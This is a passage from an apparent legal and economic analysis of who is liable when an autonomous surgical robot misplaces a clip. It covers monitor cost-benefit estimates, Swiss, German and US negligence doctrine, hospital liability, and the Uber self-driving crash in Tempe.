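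The main danger is that two robots need attention at once. Suppose each robot needs the monitor's full attention for 10% of the operation, at random moments. Two robots will both need it 1% of the time. With four robots, at least two will need it at once about 5% of the time. If all four operations start at eight in the morning and follow the same sequence, overlaps will be more frequent because the robots will reach the dangerous steps together. Anesthesiologists have the same difficulty with the first operations of the day.

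Unlike a patient who has stopped breathing, though, a robot can sometimes wait. A robot that places clips could hold still until the monitor was free to approve the next one, so if two robots needed approval at once, the result would be a delay instead of an injury. If each of SRT-H's eight clips and cuts took 15 seconds to check, the monitor would spend two minutes on each gallbladder and could serve many operating rooms. A robot that held tissue under tension could not wait in the same way. The robot would also have to stop safely if the video link failed.

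### When a monitor pays for itself

A hospital can estimate whether a monitor is worth the money. Let *p* be the chance per operation that the robot causes a preventable harm which the surgeon would miss. Let *d* be the share of these harms that the monitor stops, *L* the loss when one occurs, and *c* the cost of the monitor per operation. The monitor pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The loss should include the patient's suffering and lost income as well as the cost of treatment. A hospital that counts only its own expenses will hire too few monitors, unless the law makes it pay for the rest.

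The table compares two versions of a robot assistant that places clips during a gallbladder operation. One errs in 1% of its steps, and a mature version errs in 0.1%. Most errors are harmless or caught by the surgeon. The values of *d* are detection rates from Wolfe and colleagues' experiment for the first robot and from the airport game for the mature one. The other values are assumptions, including the monitor's cost of $100 for an hour of work, which covers the 29 minutes of surgery and some preparation.

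| | New robot | Mature robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harm the surgeon would miss (*p*) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Share of harms the monitor stops (*d*) | 70% | 27% |
| Loss from each harm (*L*) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss the monitor prevents (*p* × *d* × *L*) | $350 | $13.50 |
| Cost of the monitor (*c*) | $100 | $100 |
| Does the monitor pay? | Yes | No |

The mature robot is ten times as reliable as the new one, and its monitor is worth about 1/26 as much, because the monitor has fewer errors to catch and misses a larger share of them. A hospital should therefore expect to need monitors most when a robot is new, and should check periodically whether they are still worth their cost.

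The hospital can also use this calculation to decide how skilled the monitor should be. Suppose a second surgeon would cost $400 and stop 90% of the new robot's harms, preventing $450 of expected loss. That is more than the surgeon's wages. But the surgeon would prevent only $100 more of expected loss than the $100 monitor and would cost $300 more, so the hospital should choose the cheaper monitor.

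Premise 5 raises a different question, which is whether the hospital should use the robot at all. Suppose that the robot replaces an assistant who also cost $100, and has no other benefit. Ignore the robot's price, and assume that the human assistant would not have caused these harms. Compared with keeping the human assistant, the hospital gains or loses the following amounts per operation:

| Arrangement | New robot | Mature robot |
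|---|---|---|
| Robot without a monitor | Loses $400 | Gains $50 |
| Robot with a monitor | Loses $150 | Loses $36.50 |

The new robot needs a monitor, but even then the hospital would do better with the human assistant. The mature robot is worth using, but only without a monitor. This pattern does not depend on the particular numbers. If a monitor costs as much as the person replaced and is still worth hiring, the harm the monitor prevents must cost more than the robot saves in wages. The robot therefore costs more than it saves without a monitor, and with one it saves nothing and still causes the harms the monitor misses. Premise 5 is correct for a robot whose only benefit is replacing a person who costs as much as the monitor.

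This no longer holds if the robot has another benefit larger than the remaining loss. Maestro was associated with stomach bypass operations that were 13 minutes shorter. If a minute in the operating room costs $30 (another assumption), the difference is worth $390 per operation, more than enough to pay a monitor for two or three hours. Fewer harmful mistakes than the human assistant it replaces would be another such benefit.

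Sharing a monitor among robots can also change the result. A robot between the two in the table might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 harm that the surgeon would miss, and a monitor might stop half of these harms. Without a monitor, the robot saves $100 in wages and causes $100 in expected harm, so the hospital breaks even. If the robot has its own $100 monitor, the hospital loses $50. If one monitor watches four robots, at $25 each, the hospital gains $25 per robot.

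That gain depends on the monitor still catching half of the harms while watching four operations, and the anesthesia figures are a reason to doubt that. But a shared monitor would be worthwhile as long as they stopped more than a quarter of the harms.

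## When the supervising surgeon is negligent

Suppose the hospital has hired no monitor, and the robot in the gallbladder example closes its clip on the common bile duct while the surgeon is dissecting near the artery. The patient can sue the surgeon, and in some countries a prosecutor can also charge the surgeon with a crime. Either would normally have to show that the surgeon was negligent. Premises 1 and 4 then become legal questions about how closely a surgeon must watch a robot and whether the law excuses someone for failing to do what nobody could have done.

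### Negligence and the standard of care

Negligence means causing harm through a lack of care. Courts judge it by the standard of care, which is what a competent professional would have done in the same circumstances. A surgeon who meets this standard is not negligent, even if the patient is badly hurt.

Article 12 of the Swiss Criminal Code, in the English text of Lawbrary's *Intention and negligence*, ties the care a person owes to the circumstances and to that person's own capabilities. Swiss courts still hold a weak surgeon to the standard they can expect of a member of that surgeon's specialty. In the Lucerne Obergericht's *OG 1994 53* (1994), a doctor appealed against a conviction for negligently causing a patient's severe brain damage, and the judges used the rules of the medical art as the standard of care.

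In a civil case, the patient seeks money, which often comes from an insurer. In a criminal case, the state seeks to punish the surgeon personally and must meet a higher standard of proof. Under Article 125 of the Swiss Criminal Code (1937), negligently injuring someone carries up to three years in custody or a monetary penalty. Prosecutors need a complaint from the victim unless the injury is serious, in which case they must act even without one.

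Countries differ in how often they use criminal law against doctors. *Who is Liable for the Mistake in Treatment* (Vuletić and Koprivčić, 2023) explains that German and Austrian prosecutors rely on the general offenses of causing bodily harm, while Croatia and Slovenia have a special offense for negligent treatment. In the United States, nearly all disputes over negligent treatment are civil.

A prosecutor must also prove that the surgeon's carelessness caused the injury. Vuletić and Koprivčić describe a Croatian case in which three doctors failed to arrange tests for a patient who then died. Prosecutors dropped the charge because nobody could establish that the tests would have saved him. In the gallbladder case, a prosecutor would have to show that an attentive surgeon would have stopped the clip in time. This may be impossible if the clip closes as fast as STAR drives its needle.

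The harm must also have been foreseeable. Gleß and Weigend (2014), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, point out that even the developer of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, and that this unpredictability comes with its usefulness in new situations. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, ask whether the user must foresee the particular harm or only that something might go wrong. The answer makes little difference for the misplaced clip, because human surgeons sometimes mistake one duct for the other, and any surgeon could foresee that a robot might do so too.

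Common practice among surgeons can affect the standard of care. In another Croatian case, two gynecologists had not ordered blood tests for a patient who died of sepsis. According to the expert evidence, good practice required the tests, but the court acquitted the doctors because most Croatian doctors would not have ordered them either. If courts reasoned this way about robots, complacency could lower the standard, because a surgeon who stopped watching a reliable robot would not be negligent once most other surgeons had stopped too.

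### What Swiss law requires of the surgeon

The five premises come from Janneke de Snaijer's argument about Swiss criminal law, which Hörnle summarizes in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*. De Snaijer starts with teleoperated robots, for which she finds the law clear. The da Vinci's arms are an extension of the surgeon's hands, so the surgeon is as responsible for a cut made with the robot as for one made with a scalpel. If the robot moves against the surgeon's commands or fails completely, the manufacturer or whoever maintains the robot may be responsible.

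Much of the surgeon's responsibility begins before the operation. The surgeon must know how the robot works, as a driver must know a car without being a mechanic, and must be able to finish the operation without the robot. De Snaijer cites one doctor's estimate that a surgeon needs at least 15 da Vinci operations to become familiar with the console and 50 more to use it properly, though no medical organization's guideline requires that number.

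A surgeon who uses an independent robot must also define the plan correctly, program the robot, and watch its movements during the operation, ready to intervene at any time. Swiss lawyers call the surgeon a "guarantor of supervision". A guarantor has a legal duty to prevent harm, so a court can treat the surgeon's failure to stop the robot like an act that caused the injury.

This duty has a limit, which is the legal form of premise 4. Under Swiss law, people are not to blame for what they could not have prevented even by doing everything humanly possible. If the robot cuts healthy tissue and a careful surgeon in the same position could not have regained control in time, the supervising surgeon was not negligent.

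Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a statement of Swiss law. The surgeon must monitor as closely as a careful surgeon would, but this will not always prevent harm. The word "guarantor" is misleading here because the surgeon does not guarantee the result.

### After a warning

The surgeon has more duties once the robot gives an alert. According to de Snaijer, the surgeon must know what the robot's alerts mean, check whether an alert is correct and respond to it, if necessary by completing the operation without the robot. A surgeon who misses an alert through inattention, or ignores it without understanding it, is criminally negligent if the patient is hurt as a result.

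A surgeon who thinks the alert is wrong may override it, but needs a good reason and should record that reason. De Snaijer's example is CARLO, a robot that cuts bone with a laser. If CARLO signals that it cannot cut the bone in a certain way and the surgeon goes ahead anyway, the surgeon should explain why in the records. De Snaijer expects that once such robots have proved consistently reliable, surgeons who ignore their warnings will probably be negligent.

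This rule works well for alerts that are usually right, but badly for those in the earlier calculation, where only one in 51 was real. A surgeon would have to interrupt operations to write down a reason for dismissing each of the 50 false ones. A more sensible test would be whether the surgeon looked at the clip, which takes a second or two, before dismissing the alert.

Hörnle raises a related problem about machines that monitor users for tiredness or drunkenness and warn them. If courts presume that anyone who ignores a warning is negligent, they hold people who work with a monitoring machine to a higher standard than people who do the same work without one. She also wonders how much allowance courts will make for people's dislike of being bossed around by a machine. A surgeon could reasonably add that this dislike is stronger when the machine is usually wrong.

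### The objection that the demand is superhuman

De Snaijer accepts that surgeons should supervise their robots, but she objects to a duty to check every movement. She argues that nobody can watch every second of a robot's work, so a law requiring it would demand something superhuman. Such a law would also defeat the purpose of the robot, which engineers developed to be more accurate and to save time. In her view, a surgeon should check the whole operating plan but not each small movement that carries it out.

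Giannini and Kwik make much the same complaint about automation in general. They call requiring permanent human oversight a crude fix because it conflicts with how human attention works and often cancels the advantages of automating the task.

The experiments on attention support the claim that constant monitoring is too much to ask of a surgeon who is also operating. The claim about the robot's purpose is only half right, because constant checking takes time but does not reduce precision.

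It is less clear that Swiss law makes the superhuman demand. De Snaijer writes that surgeons are currently liable for all possible injury unless the robot disobeys its instructions or fails completely. But she also writes that a surgeon is not negligent if a careful colleague could not have prevented the injury. If the second statement is correct, the first is too broad. A court that accepted the evidence on attention could acquit the surgeon without a new rule for robots.

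The surgeon's main difficulty is that nobody can predict how much monitoring a court will expect, because no Swiss statute or judgment settles the question. The judges will also know where the clip went, and they may see a video in which it closes in plain view. Anyone looking for the mistake in that video will find it hard to believe that a careful surgeon could have missed it.

Lawmakers often want a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an automated decision and can correct it. Susanne Beck, a German scholar of criminal law, doubts that people can do what this role requires. A driver whose car is steering itself will not pay attention every second, and a doctor who has seen a computer's diagnosis may overlook alternatives they would otherwise have considered. Beck regards these lapses as unavoidable and concludes that the law should not hold them against individuals, who often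 did not choose to use the machine.

Beck's argument is convincing for lapses that nobody could avoid, but surgeons can avoid some lapses. A surgeon who cannot watch a robot attentively for an hour can still look at it for two seconds before it cuts a duct. If the law excused all inattention because perfect attention is impossible, surgeons would have less reason to make the checks they can manage.

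### Trust between colleagues

Surgeons do not watch their human colleagues every second either. Under the principle of trust, which Swiss and German courts first developed for road traffic, each member of a team may assume that the others will do their part properly unless there are signs otherwise. Without this principle, a surgeon would have to check the anesthesiologist's work while operating, and would do both jobs worse.

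In *5 StR 55/25* (2025), Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Bundesgerichtshof, considered how far a clinician may trust a colleague. An 18-year-old man had died in 2016 after more than eight hours of dental treatment under general anesthesia. The anesthesiologist had worked without an assistant, a heart monitor, a ventilator or a device that measures carbon dioxide in the breath. A lower court acquitted the dentist because she had trusted an experienced colleague. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the acquittal and ordered a new trial because missing equipment and staff can give a clinician reason to seriously doubt a colleague's work.

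An older German case shows what a doctor should do when there are such signs. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *3 StR 271/97* (1997), a radiologist covered for his partner during vacations and used the partner's treatment times for cancer patients. The times came from tables that a physicist had produced with a computer program, and an error had made them 2.2 times too long. The radiologist knew that his partner kept poor records and skipped required inspections, but he did not check the times. The court upheld his conviction for negligently injuring five patients.

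The radiologist's mistake was much like trusting a machine, since he relied on computer figures that nobody had verified. The Bundesgerichtshof criticized him for not making even a spot check to see whether the figures were plausible, though it did not say that he should have recalculated every dose. It also held that the conditions for trusting a colleague become stricter as the risk to the patient grows. By this reasoning, a surgeon could look away while a robot held the camera, but would have to at least look before it cut something.

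No Swiss court has decided whether a surgeon may trust a robot in this way. De Snaijer thinks it is safe to assume that the principle of trust does not currently apply to robots. When a surgeon relies on a nurse who makes a mistake, the nurse can be held responsible. A robot cannot commit a crime under Swiss law, so if the surgeon could rely on it too, there might be nobody to hold responsible for its mistakes.

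The possibility that nobody will be punished is a weaker reason for caution than it seems. Swiss law already allows this when no careful surgeon could have prevented the injury, and the patient may still be able to claim compensation from the hospital or the manufacturer. A better reason is that a robot that has confused two ducts may continue without flagging a problem, whereas a nurse can notice that something looks odd and ask about it.

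### Trusting a certified robot

De Snaijer proposes letting surgeons rely on the principle of trust once a competent authority has certified the robot as safe. Until then, a principle of mistrust would apply, and a surgeon using a robot still in trials would have to watch it more closely. Her example of a suitable certificate is the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union and which Switzerland also accepts. For a surgical robot, an independent body has to issue the certificate, and the manufacturer must keep checking the robot after it goes on sale.

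The proposal has some clear advantages. Surgeons would know before the operation which rule applied to them. The people judging whether the robot was reliable would have its test results, which a surgeon usually lacks. Trust in the robot would also remain conditional, as it is between colleagues. De Snaijer says a surgeon who notices a defect must intervene even if the robot has long been in use.

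But a surgeon cannot use a robot's certification as a reason to stop monitoring it if the authority approved the robot because a surgeon would be monitoring it. The da Vinci's certification rests on its manufacturer's claim that the surgeon is in full control of the robot at all times. CARLO's manufacturer also advertises that the surgeon has full control at any time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot misplaces one clip in 1,000 and that a watching surgeon catches 90% of these errors. One clip in 10,000 then stays in the wrong place, which the authority considers acceptable. If surgeons stop watching because the robot has a certificate, the rate rises to one in 1,000, ten times what the authority approved.

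The problem arises for robots that act by themselves and whose approval assumes a supervisor, but not for the da Vinci. A surgeon using a teleoperated robot like the da Vinci needs to trust only that the arms will follow the hand controllers, and the robot's certificate gives the surgeon reason to do so.

The best reply to the objection is to certify robots for use without constant monitoring. The certifying authority would test how often the robot errs when nobody corrects it, then list the tasks during which the surgeon may look away and those that need approval. Lawmakers are already doing something similar for cars. Giannini and Kwik compare how Singapore, France and the United Kingdom try to draw a clear line between situations in which the user of an automated system is liable and those in which the user is immune. They recommend training and licensing users, and running experiments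 to test whether people can take over when the system requires it.

Such a certificate would avoid the circularity but require a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that a robot misplaces fewer than one clip in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 clips in a row without an error. SRT-H places six clips per gallbladder, so the test would take about 500 operations, or more if errors tend to cluster in difficult patients. To keep patients protected during the test, surgeons could watch every clip while reviewers counted the robot's errors from the recordings, including those the surgeon stopped.

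Existing approvals often involve much less evidence than this. For most of the surgical robots that Lee and colleagues examined, the FDA documents contained no clinical test data. If courts accepted any certificate as a reason to trust a robot, they would protect surgeons from prosecution without making patients any safer.

Even a good certificate covers only the conditions in which the robot was tested. If a manufacturer left abnormal anatomy out of its tests, as the researchers did with SRT-H's training organs, the certificate would give a surgeon no reason to trust the robot in a patient whose artery crossed the duct.

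The principle of trust would also excuse less than de Snaijer suggests. A robot assistant resembles a junior team member more than an equal colleague. Surgeons who delegate work to junior staff must still select, instruct and monitor them, although not constantly. They must also respond to signs of trouble, which a surgeon who isn't looking may miss. A court would then have to decide, much as it does now, whether a careful surgeon who was busy with the dissection would have noticed tissue turning pale at the edge of the picture.

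### Fault in undertaking

Premise 4 may be true of the moment when the clip closes, but the surgeon had already decided to operate with the robot. Under the rule of fault in undertaking (*Übernahmeverschulden*), people can be negligent for taking on a task that they should have known they could not handle. The Bundesgerichtshof applied this rule to the radiologist, who argued that his knowledge of radiation therapy was too outdated for him to notice his partner's mistakes. The court replied that he should have kept his knowledge up to date if he was going to treat patients. It added that people can also be at fault for continuing such a task.

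A surgeon who could not have watched the robot while dissecting may therefore be at fault for planning to do both. Anesthesia offers a close parallel. The Bundesgerichtshof lists earlier cases in which doctors fell below medical standards without telling the patient. In one, a doctor operated on a patient under general anesthesia without an anesthesiologist. In another, the treating doctor was also the only person monitoring the anesthetic, and the court regarded this monitoring as inadequate. That doctor could hardly have escaped blame by saying that nobody can do both jobs properly, because that is why two people are needed.

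German law has a second way to hold a doctor criminally liable for a decision made before the operation. It treats any medical intervention as bodily harm unless the patient consents, and a patient who has not been told otherwise consents only to treatment that meets medical standards. In the dental case, nobody could prove that the missing carbon dioxide monitor would have saved the patient. The court still upheld the anesthesiologist's conviction for causing bodily harm resulting in death, because he had knowingly worked below the standard without telling the patient. A surgeon might face the same charge if they knew that medical standards required a second person to watch the robot but operated alone without telling the patient. But there seems to be no such standard for robot assistants yet.

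It is fair to blame surgeons for undertaking to operate and monitor at once if they knew or should have known beforehand that the monitoring would be impossible, and had a better option. They might have asked for a second person, planned to stop dissecting whenever the robot placed a clip, or removed the gallbladder without the robot. It is also fair to blame surgeons who have never practiced taking over from the robot, since they can easily check this beforehand.

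The rule is unfair to a surgeon who had good reason to believe the monitoring was possible. If the manufacturer's training course taught that an occasional glance was enough, and no published research contradicted this, the surgeon could not have known better. Beck's point about people who did not choose the machine also applies. A surgeon who objects to operating without a monitor but is overruled by the hospital is less to blame than one who volunteers, though going ahead may still be wrong if the danger is obvious. Whether such a surgeon is morally to blame is a separate question.

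The rule could also be too broad. If nobody can dissect and monitor at once, every surgeon who uses the robot alone is at fault for starting, and the rule amounts to a ban on the robot. Such a ban would be reasonable if the robot were dangerous, but not if, even unmonitored, it injured fewer patients than surgeons do by hand.

This leads to what Hörnle, summarizing de Snaijer, calls contradictory standards. Surgeons risk prosecution if they use a robot and it injures someone. But once robots have become part of good medical practice, surgeons who refuse to use them and do worse by hand may also be negligent.

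The contradiction disappears if courts compare the options the surgeon had. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this kind of injury occurs in one operation in 400 by hand, one in 1,000 with an unmonitored robot, and one in 2,000 with a robot and a monitor. If no monitor is available and the operation cannot wait, using the robot alone is the most careful choice. The surgeon is then not negligent for starting, or for missing an error that no careful surgeon in that position would have caught. If a trained nurse was free to watch the robot and the surgeon did not ask, the surgeon may well be at fault, even though the unmonitored robot was safer than operating by hand.

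The comparison also depends on the individual surgeon. The duty to adopt better technology does not require surgeons to use it badly, so a surgeon who operates well by hand but has barely used the robot should operate by hand or refer the patient to a colleague who can use the robot.

### The Robodoc decision

German courts compared a robot with manual surgery in this way in a civil case about Robodoc, a robot that mills bone for hip implants. The plaintiff in the Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 323/04* (2006) received an artificial hip in September 1995. The operation took five and a half hours. The implant fitted exactly, but a nerve was damaged and she was left with impaired movement in her leg and foot. She sued the hospital's operator, its medical director and the surgeon. According to ZWP online, a German dental publication, this was the court's first decision on robotic surgery.

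The court held that doctors may use a new method only if they have responsibly weighed its expected benefits and its known or suspected drawbacks against standard treatment, with the patient's welfare in mind. The lower court had found that Robodoc was not inferior to manual surgery and that the hospital's team was specially trained. Using the robot was therefore not an error in itself.

The surgeon had not made a mistake during the operation either. An expert testified that a surgeon fitting a new hip socket cannot always avoid overstretching the nerve in the confined space. The length of the operation did not prove carelessness, because setting up the robot and taking measurements takes time, and the surgeon also had to rebuild part of the socket and cut through nearly 15 cm of fat.

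The hospital's doctors should have told the plaintiff explicitly that Robodoc might carry unknown risks, because it was still new, having first been tested on patients in 1992. They did not, but she still lost her case because they had warned her about nerve damage, even though they were describing the conventional operation. Nerve damage was the injury she suffered, so she had accepted that risk. In the court's view, she could not recover damages for the doctors' failure to mention other risks that never materialized.

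The case supports the comparative approach to fault in undertaking but gives little guidance on monitoring. The plaintiff did not show that the robot had made an error, so the Bundesgerichtshof had no reason to ask how closely the surgeon should have watched it. Gleß and Weigend cite two other German civil judgments on milling robots, but they cite them on whether surgeons may use such robots at all.

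The ruling on disclosure could still matter to surgeons who work with robot assistants. Before using a new robot, they would have to tell the patient that it might involve unknown risks. If they knew that nobody would be watching the robot during part of the operation, an honest explanation would presumably include that too.

### The same conduct in the United States

An American patient would bring a civil malpractice claim and would have to show that the surgeon owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the injury. The patient has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, so a case that would fail in a criminal court could succeed as a civil claim. Expert witnesses, usually other surgeons, would tell the jury how closely a competent surgeon watches such a robot.

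Arguing that the robot acted by itself would probably not help the surgeon much. *In the Hands of a Robot* (Pai, Jeyaraman and colleagues, 2023) found that courts have mostly treated robots as tools and expected surgeons to check what the robots propose to do. Using a robot does not reduce the surgeon's accountability. Pai and colleagues, who write about several countries and not just the United States, warn that surgeons may become the convenient people to blame while the law remains unclear. They compare this to self-driving cars, where some drivers have been blamed for crashes they could do little to avoid.

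A jury might instead put more of the blame on the robot. Pai and colleagues describe research in which people judged accidents involving automation more harshly than similar ones without it, and put more of the blame on the automation and its creators. The surgeon's lawyer would then have good reason to keep the jury's attention on the robot.

American lawyers do not need a separate rule like fault in undertaking, because the patient can argue that a competent surgeon would not have used the robot without proper training or a second person to watch it. The patient is likely to challenge the surgeon's training, since Pai and colleagues find that most places have no standard system for certifying surgeons to use robots. A jury would have to decide from expert testimony how much practice was enough.

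A criminal charge would be unlikely. Vuletić and Koprivčić report that American prosecutors pursue only very serious medical errors, and give the example of Joseph Verbrugge, an anesthesiologist in Denver. An eight-year-old boy died during an operation in 1993 after Verbrugge failed to notice changes in the boy's pulse and temperature. Prosecutors alleged that Verbrugge had dozed off for 20 to 30 minutes, and the hospital had warned him about sleeping during surgery. A court convicted him of a lesser offense, and he lost his license in two states.

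Verbrugge's job was to monitor the boy, and the surgeons relied on him to do it while they operated. The surgeon in the gallbladder example missed the clip because of another task that the patient also needed. This makes the surgeon's lapse far more excusable than Verbrugge's, and it is hard to imagine an American prosecutor treating it as a crime.

### Who would be at fault for the misplaced clip

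Whether the surgeon in the example was negligent depends on details the example leaves open. The table shows the probable answers under current Swiss and German criminal law, and under de Snaijer's proposal if an authority had certified the robot for use without constant monitoring. No court has decided such a case, so the answers are predictions. They assume the prosecutor can prove that the surgeon's lapse caused the injury.

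| What happened | Current law | With trust in certified robots |
|---|---|---|
| There was no sign of trouble, and nobody could have stopped the clip | Not negligent, unless it was careless to start | Not negligent |
| There was no sign of trouble, but the surgeon could have paused to check the clip's position before it closed | Probably negligent | Probably not negligent |
| The robot had already misplaced a clip in this operation | Negligent | Negligent |
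| The patient's ducts were abnormal, and the manufacturer had tested the robot only on normal ones | Negligent if the surgeon should have known | Negligent if the surgeon should have known |
| The robot gave a warning, and the surgeon dismissed it without looking | Negligent | Negligent |
| The surgeon had never learned how to take over from the robot | Negligent for starting | Negligent for starting |

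De Snaijer's proposal changes the result only in the second row, but that row probably describes the most common situation, in which there is no warning, nothing is unusual about the patient, and the surgeon could have looked up but was concentrating on the artery. Under current law, that surgeon has to hope the court accepts the dissection as a good enough reason for not looking up.

The surgeon also has a second chance to find the mistake before the robot cuts the duct, which weakens the defense that monitoring was impossible. A prosecutor would therefore do better to ignore the moment the clip closed and ask why the surgeon didn't look at the duct before letting the robot cut it, or before finishing the operation.

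## The liability of the hospital, the monitoring assistant and the manufacturer

If a surgical robot mistakenly clips a patient's common bile duct, the patient can sue others besides the surgeon. The hospital decided who would be in the operating room, and the manufacturer sold a robot that can confuse two ducts. If the hospital assigned an assistant to monitor the robot, the assistant also missed the mistake. A claim against the hospital, the manufacturer or the assistant may succeed even if the surgeon did nothing wrong.

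### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if its managers were careful. If a patient is injured because the nurse assigned to watch the robot looked away, the patient can therefore claim compensation from the hospital. In the United States this rule may not cover the surgeon, because many surgeons operate in hospitals that do not employ them. In Germany, a hospital that has agreed to treat a patient is generally liable for everyone it uses to provide the treatment.

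A hospital can also be negligent in its own choices of equipment, training and staff, which American lawyers call corporate negligence. Washington State's highest court adopted the doctrine in 1984, reasoning that hospitals are well placed to monitor their doctors and that liability gives them a financial reason to ensure those doctors are competent.

The Washington Supreme Court returned to these reasons in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), a case about the da Vinci. In 2008 a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center used the robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The surgeon had done at least 80 such operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Harrison required only two supervised robotic procedures, while two other Washington hospitals required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons do not become confident with the robot until they have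 done 150 to 250 procedures.

Taylor was also a poor choice for a first unsupervised operation. He was obese and had already had lower abdominal surgery, and the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, advised surgeons to avoid both kinds of patient. The surgeon tore Taylor's rectal wall and had to convert to open surgery. Taylor needed a colostomy bag, could no longer walk unaided, and died about four years later. The hospital settled before trial, so no jury decided whether two supervised operations were enough training.

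Hospitals have a lot of freedom in decisions about training and monitoring. According to The Regulatory Review's *Robotic Surgeries Need Regulatory Attention*, manufacturers, doctors and hospitals share responsibility for training once the FDA has approved a robot. The article describes a proposal for hospitals to review each surgeon's first five robotic operations. A hospital with a robot assistant would have to decide whether to have anyone watch it, and how to train both the people who watch it and those who operate beside it.

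### The barge without an attendant

American lawyers often approach such decisions through the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. Its attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Two men from a tug carelessly adjusted the barge's lines while moving other barges, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank.

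Was the barge's owner partly to blame because the bargee was away? Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depends on the probability that the barge breaks loose (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of preventing it (*B*). The owner is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand applied the formula without figures. He noted that the harbor was crowded and that tugs were constantly moving barges, so the owner should have expected someone to handle the lines carelessly. The court held that the owner should have kept a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for leaving. The bargee in this case had been away for 21 hours and had made up a story to explain his absence.

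For a hospital, *B* is the cost of a monitoring assistant. In the earlier break-even example, which uses invented figures, a $100 monitor prevents $350 of expected loss with a new robot but only $13.50 with a mature one. A hospital that provided no monitor would therefore be negligent with the new robot but not with the mature one.

But the court required a bargee only during the hours when tugs were moving barges, and a hospital might likewise need a monitor only while the robot is clipping and cutting. By the earlier estimate, checking SRT-H's clips and cuts would take two minutes. If a competent nurse already in the room could spare them, the cost would be $3.33 at $100 an hour. That is less than $13.50, so the hospital could be negligent for not assigning the nurse to watch even a mature robot.

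The court also asked what the bargee could have prevented. The men from the tug would have ignored his protests about the lines, so his absence did not cause the collision, and the barge's owner could recover the collision damage in full. But if the bargee had been aboard, he would have noticed the leak and called for help, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

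A court could divide the injury in the gallbladder example in the same way. If the clip closed in a fraction of a second, a monitor might not have been able to stop it. But a monitor could have seen that the clip was on the wrong duct before the robot made its cut. The hospital would then be liable for the cut duct, which needs a surgical repair, but not for the misplaced clip.

### Why the formula may not settle the matter

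*P* × *L* is the whole expected loss, so using it assumes that the precaution always works. A bargee who was awake would probably notice his barge sinking, but a monitor may miss many errors. A court should therefore count only the harm a monitor would prevent. The figures of $350 and $13.50 include only that harm.

Nobody can be very confident about *P* for a new robot. The FDA's malfunction reports contain little information about robots that clip the wrong duct without malfunctioning. A hospital could count the errors itself, but its lawyers may worry that a patient would use the count as evidence. The formula also compares one precaution at a time. If the robot can pause before each cut and show the surgeon the duct, a hospital that uses this feature might be careful enough without a monitoring assistant.

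Custom is another difficulty. Hand left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, because that might depend on the custom of the harbor. Courts usually give custom even more weight in malpractice cases, so if no hospital employs monitoring assistants, a patient will struggle to prove that this one should have. But custom is not always a defense. Hand cited an 1843 decision against the owners of a schooner that broke loose with nobody aboard, although leaving ships empty was the custom in that harbor.

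Some people object to the formula itself, because it permits a hospital to leave a patient at risk whenever prevention costs even slightly more than the expected injury. The hospital keeps the savings while the patient suffers the harm. In ordinary negligence cases, judges usually tell juries to ask what a reasonable person would have done, not to compare the cost of prevention with the expected loss. A jury that learned the hospital had saved $100 by leaving the robot unwatched might not care whether the expected loss was $90 or $110.

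### What a monitoring assistant owes the patient

A monitoring assistant must do the job as carefully as a competent person with the same training would. That means watching the robot when it can cause harm, stopping it or speaking up when something looks wrong, and telling the team before leaving. An assistant who doesn't know the anatomy well enough to judge whether a clip is placed correctly should say so before the operation.

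The monitoring assistant does not promise to catch every error. Experienced radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers inserted into their normal work, so a missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. A recording of the assistant looking at a phone would give the patient a much stronger case. The patient would still usually claim from the hospital, which has more money and is liable for the assistant as its employee.

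The surgeon may also have to pay for the assistant's mistake. Under an American doctrine called "captain of the ship", a surgeon was liable for the negligence of everyone in the operating room, including nurses the hospital employed. The doctrine spread when many hospitals were charities that patients could not sue, which left the surgeon as the main person who could pay. Most states later ended that immunity, and many courts have since rejected or narrowed the doctrine. Those courts usually ask whether the surgeon controlled the assistant's work or had the right to.

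A surgeon dissecting near an artery has little control over how an assistant watches a screen. But the surgeon could be at fault for accepting an obviously untrained assistant, or for sending the assistant to fetch equipment just before the robot made a cut.

Swiss and German law should lead to a similar result, because the principle of trust covers human colleagues even if it does not yet cover robots. If the hospital provides a monitoring assistant, the surgeon can therefore trust the assistant to watch the robot. A surgeon who noticed that the assistant was distracted would have to resume watching or stop the robot.

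### The test driver in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had hired Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat and take over if the software failed. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened:

| Time before impact | What happened |
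|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg, but never identified her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognized that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
| About 0.2 seconds | The software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez began to steer |

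Vasquez had spent 34% of her driving time on public roads that night looking down. Her phone account streamed a television show throughout the trip, though her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make the impact less severe.

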